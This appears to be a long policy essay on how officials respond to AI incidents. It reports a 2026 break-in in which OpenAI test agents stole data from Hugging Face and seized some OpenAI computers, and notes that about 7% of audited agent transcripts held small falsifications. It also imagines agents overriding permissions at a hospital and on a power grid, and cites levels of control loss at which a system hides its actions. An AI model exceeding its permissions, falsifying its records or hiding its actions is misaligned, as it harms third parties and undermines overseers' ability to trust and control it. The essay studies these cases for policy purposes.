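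By September, officials were reacting to warnings about AI as well as to the break-in. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri used these warnings to support his investigation of OpenAI. In the same week, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026).

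A break-in with limited damage can't justify such a ban on its own, because the case for a ban depends mainly on what people expect from future systems. An adviser should also not count the researchers' warnings as independent evidence, since the researchers had seen the same incidents.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. Hawley wanted companies to be liable for the damage their systems cause, a principle he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability doesn't require Congress to know the cause of an incident, because the company has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent harm. But the damages for this break-in would probably have been small for a company of OpenAI's size, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

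The details of any new law would matter too. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked senators to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and a website for sharing models probably would not count as critical infrastructure. A law passed on these terms in response to the break-in might therefore not have covered it.

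Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so heavily would let rogue agents run loose. Gallego has a point about China's interest in control, but that doesn't mean China would adopt the same limits as the United States. The break-in provides little evidence on whether it would. China's response also matters less to most of the proposals than these remarks suggest, because monitoring a test causes far less delay than a pause.

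Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack, partly because American models refused requests that looked like hacking. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that the United States should therefore support open models that can compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead. A forecaster who knew only that a Chinese model had helped could not have predicted which lesson an official would draw.

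### The lawsuit and the White House accord

Some later measures are clearly connected to the break-in. Alabama's attorney general cited it when he issued his subpoena in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation because of it, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He had already obtained binding security commitments from OpenAI when he approved its restructuring the year before. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A court case could force OpenAI to reveal more about the warnings it missed. But Bonta had an agreement with OpenAI to enforce, so his lawsuit doesn't show that another state would respond the same way to a similar incident.

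It is less clear whether the break-in led to the White House accord. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's admission. But Trump had already issued an order on voluntary testing in June, and Kahn and Forlini date a report that the White House was considering an industry standards body to the week before the admission. The break-in may have sped up a plan that officials already had, or turned it towards internal safety, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that it did.

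One later demand, that AI companies report rogue behaviour, fits the summer's events more closely. The task force overseeing the accord made it in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it set the first deadlines, giving each company until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is voluntary, and a company faces no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

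### Whether the response is too strong or too weak

People who think officials have overreacted can argue that nobody was hurt, that the companies had instructed the agents to hack, and that the usual safeguards were off. Without a new law, OpenAI paused some training, delayed its largest planned run and began monitoring the kinds of tests that had gone wrong. Some of the loudest warnings come from companies that benefit when their products seem powerful. If officials respond by discouraging dangerous tests, companies may learn less about their models. Companies that search their records may also regret publishing what they find.

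The first reason to think the response is too weak is that little of it is compulsory. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response. The government had also kept the details of its June testing framework confidential, and a coalition of advocates objected to this in a letter published by ARI (2026). METR's staff spent only six days at OpenAI, and their investigation focused mostly on a single week. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, so a future investigation may have less reliable records.

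On balance, the alarm in Washington seems justified, but the policies that followed are too weak and narrow. Two companies found recklessness in their own agents, which is worth investigating even though the damage was small. Most early demands concerned test security, and the accord leaves companies free to miss its deadlines. Officials also gave far less attention to the Mexican thefts, which harmed many more people. They should not assume that an attack matters less because a person directed it.

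### What to expect next

There is about an 80% chance that all six companies will say by the end of January that they have hired an auditor, since hiring one is cheap and failing to would be embarrassing. There is perhaps a 15% chance that the federal government will require those auditors, by the end of 2027, to examine how training affects agents' behaviour. Companies guard their training methods closely, and officials can easily announce that the companies have auditors without asking what the auditors can see.

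A binding federal law on testing or monitoring AI agents has perhaps a 15% chance of passing by the end of 2027. Members of both parties want one, but they disagree about whether to start with audits, liability or a shutdown rule, and the president has preferred voluntary commitments. A new state law is several times as likely. By early September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois had called for an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports.

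Another company will almost certainly disclose in 2027 that an agent entered someone else's systems without permission. If the break-in happened during a test and did little damage, the reaction will probably be weaker than in 2026, because the story will be familiar and the company will have a list of fixes ready. Officials may then take the weaker reaction as a sign that the problem is under control.

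The next case to change many minds will more likely involve an agent doing ordinary work for a customer. Suppose an agent managing a hospital's supplies can't complete an order, breaks into a supplier's system to change it, and delays medicines for other hospitals. Officials could no longer blame a badly isolated test, and liability would probably become their top priority.

Officials could prepare for that case now by asking each developer how many times per million ordinary tasks its agents try to exceed their permissions, and how many of those attempts the safeguards stop. A very low rate of attempts, confirmed by outsiders, would be a good reason to treat the break-ins of 2026 mainly as a problem with tests. If attempts were common and the safeguards stopped nearly all of them, near misses would have been happening every day without officials knowing.

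## Forecasting the lessons of a serious AI accident

No accident that AI clearly caused has yet killed hundreds of people, shut down an industry or led to a treaty. We have to forecast what leaders would learn from such an accident by looking at disasters in other fields. Nuclear power is the most useful comparison, because governments drew very different conclusions from its three famous accidents.

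### Three reactor accidents and the ozone hole

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator in the control room showed it as closed. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the 2 million people in the area received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

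The commission's reforms matched the causes of the accident well. It overhauled operator training and control-room instruments, required plants to report significant events immediately, and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. The industry also founded its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but no treaty followed.

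The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, and it gave a full account only in August. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which now has 136 parties, requires a country to warn others if radiation might cross a border. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* sets out how countries request and offer help.

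In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident has the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding rule on reactor safety, but in 2015 the parties to the main safety treaty settled for a declaration.

Protecting the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, is the usual example of success. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has cut the use of ozone-destroying substances by about 98% since 1990.

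| Event | Harm | Was the cause clear? | Did harm cross borders? | What was ready? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No detectable health effects | Yes, within months | No | A strong national regulator | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl | Dozens of early deaths; more than 300,000 people moved | The source was clear within days | Yes | A UN-linked nuclear agency that could draft treaties | Two treaties in five months |
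| Fukushima | About 150,000 people evacuated; few or no radiation deaths | Yes | Very little | The same agency and the 1986 treaties | A non-binding plan |
| Ozone hole | More skin cancer expected | Strong theory, but the hole itself was unexplained | Yes | A UN forum and substitutes for CFCs | The Montreal Protocol |

### Whether the right conditions produce an agreement

Comparisons like this one have led to the claim that a disaster produces an international agreement when five conditions hold: an institution can bring governments together, the cause is obvious, several countries suffer harm, their political interests align, and a remedy is ready. Chernobyl fits well. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the Soviet Union as a member and employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. Without it, governments would first have had to agree, during the Cold War, on who should host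 the talks.

Other cases fit this pattern less well. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still collecting the measurements that would show what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025, even though people still disputed the origin of COVID-19 and relations between the United States and China were poor. That agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States. A disputed cause may therefore make an agreement slower and weaker without preventing it.

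Fukushima may have produced no treaty partly because the harm stayed mostly in Japan, and partly because governments had already agreed after Chernobyl to warn and help each other. The Swiss proposal suggests that governments still had something to agree on, and that politics prevented an agreement.

The five conditions are a reasonable checklist, but there is little evidence that they decide the outcome. Five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways, and there are only five cases here, counting COVID, so many other lists would fit them equally well. It is also hard to judge whether interests aligned without looking at the result, because governments that sign a treaty will seem to have had compatible interests. Governments can also reach agreement without a disaster, as they did with the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

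An agreement is also a poor measure of what leaders have learned. Neither of the 1986 treaties would have stopped the Chernobyl reactor from exploding. They dealt with the Soviet silence, which had angered neighbouring countries and was easy to fix. By analogy, the first treaty after a serious AI accident would probably require governments to warn one another about dangerous systems, and leave the training and testing of those systems to national law.

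### What it cost to close reactors

Germany decided around 2000 to close all its reactors by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the deadline into the 2030s. After Fukushima, about 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power. Merkel suspended the extension almost at once. By the end of May, her government had returned to the 2022 deadline and decided to close eight of the country's 17 reactors immediately.

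Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, compared German power generation up to 2017 with a statistical model's estimate of what it would have been if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the nuclear power. They put the cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still found that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

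A rough calculation suggests that the closures caused more deaths than they prevented. Suppose they caused only 500 deaths a year, less than half the earlier estimate. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 years combined and had two accidents of the highest severity. At that rate, the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 would have had one such accident about every 725 years. The closures would have saved lives overall only if that accident killed more than 360,000 people. Most estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll range from thousands to tens of thousands. Two accidents are too few to give a precise rate, but the true rate would have to be far higher to reverse the result.

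This looks like overlearning, with two qualifications. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, partly because of its waste, so after Fukushima the country was returning to an old policy more than learning a new lesson. Germany could also have closed coal plants first. The deaths resulted from its choice of replacement fuel, which got much less attention than the reactors did.

In Japan, closing reactors raised the price of electricity. Jarvis and colleagues cite research by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, who found that people used less energy as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. The three researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014.

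The largest estimates concern Chernobyl. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes three economists, Makarin, Qian and Wang, who calculate that the accident led to 389 fewer nuclear plants over 38 years. They estimate that people in democracies lost more than 318 million years of life to the resulting air pollution, including 141 million in the United States. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) reports that delays to new plants also kept older, less safe ones running longer. In that respect, the reaction to Chernobyl made nuclear power more dangerous. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which Qian sees as a sign that energy companies influenced the response.

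These totals assume that countries would have kept building reactors at the earlier pace, which is doubtful for the United States, so the American figure is probably too high. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) interprets the same research as showing that Chernobyl ended American reactor construction. But American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Chernobyl may have delayed or ended work on plants already under construction, but it can't explain why utilities ordered no reactors in the previous seven years.

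A restriction on AI could do similar hidden harm. If a diagnostic system kills 30 patients, and a minister bans similar systems that were saving 200 people a year, the public will know who the 30 were but not which patients died because of the ban.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

The German calculation depends on a rough limit to how many people a reactor accident can kill. Nobody has established such a limit for AI. If advanced systems had even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, and strict restrictions could be justified even if they had large drawbacks. People who reject that estimate will see the same restrictions as an overreaction like the German phase-out. An accident that kills 30 patients does little to settle the disagreement, because it is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

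The cause of an AI accident may also be harder to identify than that of a nuclear accident, where investigators can measure fallout and trace it to a reactor. If an AI system that manages intensive care wards shut down ventilators in a dozen hospitals, one hospital might blame a power failure, another might blame a faulty update, and a third might suspect sabotage by an employee. By the time investigators connected the deaths, many people would have settled on an explanation, and the developer might have replaced the model.

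AI is harder to withdraw after an accident than nuclear power, because governments can switch off a reactor, which is one large, licensed machine, but can't recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it. Closing reactors reduces a country's electricity supply, whereas many leaders fear that restricting AI would make their country lose a race with others. A serious accident could therefore persuade them to develop AI faster.

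### Sputnik and Iraq

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An American admiral called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Most Americans vaguely knew that the Soviets had the hydrogen bomb and had tested a long-range missile that August, but the satellite alarmed them far more. Within a year Congress passed a law to expand science teaching, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled.

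Investing in science was a reasonable response to a capable rival. But Sputnik showed only that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, and many politicians treated it as evidence that they had already built far more missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs confirmed the following year that the United States had more missiles.

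Leaders can draw the same lesson from an AI accident as from Sputnik, because a system that does a lot of damage is clearly powerful. If a foreign AI system disables a port, a defence minister may well ask why her own country has nothing like it.

Leaders can also apply a lesson to a different target. The September 11 attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Al-Qaeda had planned them from Afghanistan, but in 2003 the United States also invaded Iraq, whose government was not involved. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that some American officials already wanted to overthrow that government and used the attacks as an opportunity. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998. Officials also argued that after September 11 they could no longer risk a hostile state giving terrible weapons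 to terrorists, which extended the lesson from one terrorist group to a whole class of possible threats. In a *Washington Post* poll in August 2003, 69% of Americans thought it likely that Saddam had been personally involved in the attacks.

The essay suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor accident, caused by a fairly stupid AI system, to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its authors would welcome such a ban. But other groups have different targets, such as Chinese developers, freely available models or the companies' liability for harm. Whichever group has a plan ready may get the policy it wants.

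### Grading possible warning shots

In 2026, researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence published a framework for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to a halt. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough for governments to respond. It must also be visceral, sudden, unexpected, and likely to cause a backlash against AI development. People must believe that AI caused it, even if it didn't. The researchers also say a policy must be ready to adopt, but they don't grade accidents on this because it depends little on the kind of accident.

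Under this framework, a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists may never establish where a virus came from, let alone whether a chatbot helped to design it. The chatbot's developer might have the incriminating conversations, but it might also have deleted them or prefer to hide them. A backlash against AI is also unlikely, because doctors would probably be using AI to fight the disease, and governments would want more AI.

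Military uses of AI are less likely to serve as a warning. Armed forces introduce AI gradually and often in secret, so there may be no single moment when the public notices. Armed robots confronting a crowd would be shocking, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than AI itself. In war, robots can also save soldiers' lives. Ukraine's military says they have reduced its casualties by up to 30% in some cases, and voters who hear that may want more robots. A sudden leap in drone software could impress generals, who would be more likely to buy it than to call for a ban.

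Attacks on infrastructure look more likely to prompt a political response. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was technically more impressive and left about 230,000 people without electricity. But the power was out for only a few hours, and most people outside the security profession have forgotten the attack. Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI-driven attack by its speed. But people expect such attacks and may get used to them. The most likely response is to buy AI for defence, and if a hostile state is responsible, most of the anger will fall on that state.

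The researchers conclude that a warning shot that leads to the right response may well never come. If an event had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the last five criteria, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting all five. The real chance would be higher, because events that meet one criterion often meet others. An event can also have an effect without meeting them all. For example, the Hugging Face break-in alarmed Washington despite doing little visible damage.

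The framework also measures something narrower than whether leaders learn well. If hackers use AI to shut down a water company, and the government responds by making every water company secure its controls, that response is a failure under the framework because AI development continues. But it might be the right lesson if the attack is the only evidence considered. Leaders who already expected an attack should not change their minds much when one happens, so a muted reaction isn't always underlearning.

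### Acting without a disaster, and acting badly after one

Some people who also want a halt reply that leaders don't need a disaster to act. A reactor accident seldom threatens the politicians who regulate reactors, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war. Governments grasped what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. Concern about AI also grew quickly in 2026 without a catastrophe, and job losses could add to it.

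The nuclear example supports only half of this argument. American leaders recognised the danger early and responded by building the bomb before Germany could. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but couldn't agree on how. Leaders can evidently take a danger seriously before seeing it happen and still respond by racing. The treaties on Antarctica and outer space are better examples of restraint, though governments gave up much less by forgoing bases on the Moon than they would by limiting AI.

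*Will there be warning shots?* argues nearly the opposite, that even a clear disaster may lead to no policy or a harmful one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that they had to hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a more intelligent model would have recognized the trick.

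The essay's main example is COVID. Some experts had long warned that experiments to make viruses more dangerous could start a pandemic. Even a modest chance that a laboratory accident had caused the COVID pandemic was a strong reason to restrict the riskiest work, yet in August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted around the world. The United States did seem inclined to stop funding it, according to the essay. The example shows that an enormous disaster can leave a relevant danger mostly in place, particularly once the parties have taken sides on the cause.

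The two replies are compatible. A country where officials already understand the risk can act without a disaster, and will make better use of one if it happens. This is the main lesson of the ozone case, where substitutes for CFCs, a forum for negotiation and a decade of argument came before the discovery of the ozone hole.

### A regional power cut

In November 2026 the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would eventually cause a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) and the Danish report *AI-godfather slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026) both illustrate the warning with a sudden power cut.

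Suppose a power company in three American states lets an AI agent switch its transmission lines on and off. During a heatwave in July 2027, the agent disconnects two lines to protect a transformer, and other lines overload. Six million people lose electricity, some for three days, and about 90 die. Investigators also find that somebody used a contractor's password that night, so early reports differ on whether the agent, an engineer or a hacker was to blame.

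The best precedent is the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A software bug had disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room while power lines sagged into overgrown trees. In 2005 Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. It treated the blackout as a failure of the electricity industry and did not regulate software in general.

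The following probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how to build a forecast.

1. There is a 60% chance that investigators publicly establish the cause within six months.

2. Officials mainly blame AI with a probability of 70% if investigators establish the cause, and 40% if they don't. Overall, that gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 58%.

3. If officials blame AI, there is a 30% chance that the main federal response within two years is a binding restriction on AI agents. There is a 40% chance that it is acceleration, such as paying for more AI to protect the grid, and a 30% chance that it is neither. If they blame something else, the figures are 5%, 30% and 65%.

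4. A restriction has a 60% chance of still being in force three years later. Acceleration has an 80% chance, because the companies that receive the money will lobby to keep it.

The chance of a restriction is 0.58 × 0.3 + 0.42 × 0.05, or about 20%, and the chance that one passes and lasts is about 12%. The corresponding figures for acceleration are 36% and 29%. The power cut would therefore be more than twice as likely to lead to a lasting programme to use more AI as to a lasting restriction on it. Even if officials blame AI, lasting acceleration is more likely than a lasting restriction, at 32% against 18%.

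A lasting restriction can still fail to address the true cause of the accident. Suppose it addresses the cause 60% of the time if investigators have established it, and 25% of the time if they haven't. The chance of getting a lasting restriction that addresses the cause is then only about 6%. The table shows how both results change when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Assumption | Starting figure | Range tried | Chance of a lasting restriction | Chance of one that fits the cause |
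|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators establish the cause | 60% | 30–90% | 10–13% | 4–8% |
| Officials mainly blame AI | 58% | 40–80% | 9–15% | 4–7% |
| Officials who blame AI choose restriction | 30% | 10–50% | 5–19% | 2–9% |
| The restriction lasts three years | 60% | 40–80% | 8–16% | 4–8% |

The choice between restriction and other responses matters most. Establishing the accident's cause makes little difference to whether a restriction passes, since many officials would blame AI even without an established cause, but it roughly doubles the chance that a lasting restriction fits the cause. The investigation therefore matters much more to an adviser who wants a good restriction than to one who would accept any restriction.

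The 30% figure is also the hardest to estimate. It should be higher if Congress already has a suitable bill with supporters in both parties, or if the agent plainly acted against its instructions. It should be much lower if investigators trace the contractor's password to a foreign government. If, in that case, restriction falls to 10% and acceleration rises to 70% among officials who blame AI, the chance of a lasting restriction drops to about 5% and the chance of lasting acceleration rises to 43%.

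## What advisers can do before, during and after an incident

The forecast for the invented power cut gave only about a 6% chance of a lasting restriction that dealt with the cause. Advisers can improve such odds, but they have to do much of the work before an incident. Researchers have tested some of the methods on students, volunteer forecasters and flight crews, but few on politicians, and apparently none on a government handling a real AI incident.

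### Agreeing in advance what would change the policy

The 1976 swine flu campaign went ahead without any such agreement. *Reflections*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's history of the campaign, describes how David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control, gave the Ford administration two weeks to decide both whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it. Arguably only the decision to make it was that urgent, because manufacturers had to buy eggs to grow the vaccine in.

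Officials did review the campaign in June and July, but they kept to the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg blame this on the lack of a written list of the plan's assumptions. Two of these were that one dose per person would be enough and that Congress would not have to pass a liability law. Children's doses became a problem, and Congress did have to pass the law. Someone with the list could have seen by July that the plan was in trouble.

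Russell Alexander, one of the government's vaccine advisers, had asked what evidence would make officials change course, and what they would do instead. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend putting "Alexander's question" to every expert panel. Ideally, they would also ask for probabilities, though Sencer was proud of having refused to give any. Two experts can both vote for vaccination when one thinks a mild pandemic is likely and the other thinks a deadly one is unlikely but possible. If they have to give numbers, they will discover that they disagree.

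Neustadt and Fineberg also suggest that Sencer could have set an automatic trigger for starting the vaccinations, such as a second outbreak of an agreed size. Sencer and Donald Millar, who managed the campaign, answered this kind of criticism thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Officials had feared that once the virus had visibly spread, it would outrun vaccination. They were defending their own decision, but the objection is sound, since a trigger that fires too late is useless. A trigger also depends on somebody watching for it. The World Health Organization chose to wait and see in 1976, and *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) points out that this policy relied on uneven surveillance.

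Suppose an energy secretary is deciding whether to let AI agents switch transmission lines. She could write down that engineers must always be able to override an agent within a minute, and that one confirmed failure will return all switching to engineers the same day. Under these rules, incidents can only lead to tighter controls, so she should also write down what would persuade her to give agents more freedom, such as two summers in which they made fewer errors per thousand switches than engineers did.

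A useful trigger is much more likely to fire if the danger is real than if it isn't. In 2027, another company will almost certainly disclose a break-in by an agent, so "any new break-in" would fire whether or not agents are generally dangerous. An adviser who wants a ban might propose that trigger for this reason. One safeguard is to ask people on both sides, before they agree to a trigger, how likely they think it is to fire.

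Nobody has tested triggers like these on AI policy, but there is some experimental support for committing people early. *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) describes a 1985 experiment by Philip Tetlock in which people had to explain why writers had argued for or against affirmative action. Many attributed the arguments to the writers' own opinions, even when the writers had been unable to choose a side. People who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their explanations made this mistake much less often, but telling people afterwards made no significant difference.

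Having to justify an opinion can also backfire. It led the Danish politicians to rely more on their attitudes and less on the figures. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock, suggests one reason. Accountability mainly helps people who don't know what their audience wants to hear, and politicians usually do. The secretary should therefore probably decide on her triggers in private and then publish them, so that later reviewers can hold her to them.

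### Setting severity levels

If officials agree on severity levels beforehand, they can spend less of a crisis arguing about how serious it is. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed five levels for loss of control over an AI system. IST's *Q&A* (2026) distinguishes level 3 from level 4 by whether people can still reverse what is happening. At level 3 they can, even if several warning signs have appeared together. At level 4 they may be losing that ability, and the system may be hiding its actions or may already have done real harm.

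This leaves a lot to judgment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could still stop its agents, which suggests level 3. But the agents had already stolen data and taken over some of OpenAI's own computers, which suggests level 4. A government that adopts the levels should first use them to grade several past incidents, so that its officials learn early where they disagree.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tried this with eight criteria of its own. The scheme sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that deserve an alert, and those that governments can discard. Three kinds of incident need coordination even if nobody has been hurt: an AI system helps someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the developer loses control. The idea of acting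 before anyone is hurt comes from global health rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Under California's law, by contrast, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

The researchers ran ten incidents through the scheme. Five needed coordination, two deserved an alert and three were discarded. One of those three involved military targeting, which existing AI rules exclude, so the scheme could also discard a strike like the one on Minab. Grok's sexualised deepfakes, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour, passed only because one criterion groups incidents with a common cause. The pictures would not have seemed serious enough if judged individually.

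Some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm set to go off at any harm would sound constantly, so Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud.

They chose the ten incidents themselves, and most were already known to be serious, so their test is much better at finding missed alarms than false alarms. Neither scheme seems to have had a published trial during a live incident.

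### Drafts, exercises and training

Politicians tend to take up whichever proposal is ready, so an adviser should prepare one for each plausible cause of an incident. For AI agents on the power grid, that could mean a rule that an engineer must approve any disconnection of two or more lines, a rule on contractors' passwords, and a standard for training control-room staff. If the only draft available is a licensing bill, any blackout will look like a reason to require licenses. No experiment has tested this advice, but the record of bills after earlier disasters supports it.

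An exercise lets a leader encounter the technology before a crisis. For example, the energy secretary might sit in a mock control room while an agent disconnects lines and her staff bring her conflicting reports. Jervis's work suggests that she would remember this better than a briefing, but there is little evidence that exercises improve later decisions. In January 2017, the outgoing Obama administration took the incoming Trump team through an imaginary flu pandemic. Politico reported in 2020 that about two-thirds of the Trump officials who attended had since left the government. Advisers therefore need to repeat exercises when officials are replaced.

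An exercise can also teach the wrong lesson, because its scenario is invented. If the imaginary agent always turns on its operators, the secretary will learn a vivid and perhaps mistaken idea of how agents fail. Advisers can reduce this risk by running the exercise several times with different causes, including one in which the agent did nothing wrong.

Short training in probability is better supported by evidence. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast world events in tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies. Some took a course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to start from base rates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, reports that the trained volunteers' error scores were 6 to 11% lower than those of untrained volunteers. That is a good result for so little training, but the volunteers were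 forecasting questions with clear answers and soon learned whether they were right. Questions about AI incidents are often vaguer, and the base rates are poor.

Telling people about a bias helps much less. Renshon and Renshon describe an experiment in which people read about a common mistake in explaining others' behaviour and then made it anyway. In another, thinking for longer made people more likely to make the mistake and more confident. Training about overconfidence did make negotiators more realistic, but encouraging them to consider the other side's perspective made them more overconfident.

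Politicians may be harder to help than the public. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave the same decisions to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to non-politicians. The politicians were more likely to keep investing in a failing project and to prefer whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. The study didn't test any remedies, but the Danish politicians also resisted correction more than citizens did, so an adviser should expect methods that work on students to work less well on a minister.

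Her officials may be easier to influence. *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), by Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri, tested staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid department. They too misread data that conflicted with their politics, but discussing problems together seemed to reduce some of their biases.

### Choosing who will be in the room

*No Substitute for Experience* (2017), by the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders, argues that good advisers can't fully make up for a leader who knows little about the subject. It compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Dick Cheney and Colin Powell held senior posts under both George H. W. Bush and his son, yet planning for the second war was much worse. The elder Bush had run the CIA and served as vice-president, so his advisers knew he would notice gaps in a plan. His son had little experience of foreign policy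 and was less able to check what his advisers told him. The September 11 attacks happened between the two wars and could also account for some of the difference, so the comparison can't prove the argument.

Few heads of government have any experience with advanced AI. Hiring a brilliant technical adviser may make matters worse if nobody else can tell when the adviser is wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg saw a similar problem among flu specialists, who knew one another well and tended to oversell their case. They wanted outside scientists to check the specialists' reasoning. A leader could likewise ask for a second opinion on an AI incident from someone who has never worked with the first adviser.

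After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, Robert Kennedy suggested always having a devil's advocate. Renshon and Renshon say the weakness of this idea is that everyone knows the person is playing a part. A real dissenter looks for allies and tries to stop the plan, so making sure that actual sceptics attend is more useful. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter gave final approval for a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran just after its one sceptic, Cyrus Vance, had left town.

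The Pentagon also uses "murder boards", groups of experienced officers who try to find enough flaws in a plan to kill it. The rescue's planners didn't use one because they wanted to preserve secrecy, and the official report on the mission's failure named the lack of independent review as a possible cause. This is weak evidence that murder boards work, because nobody has counted the bad plans they let through.

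### The first days

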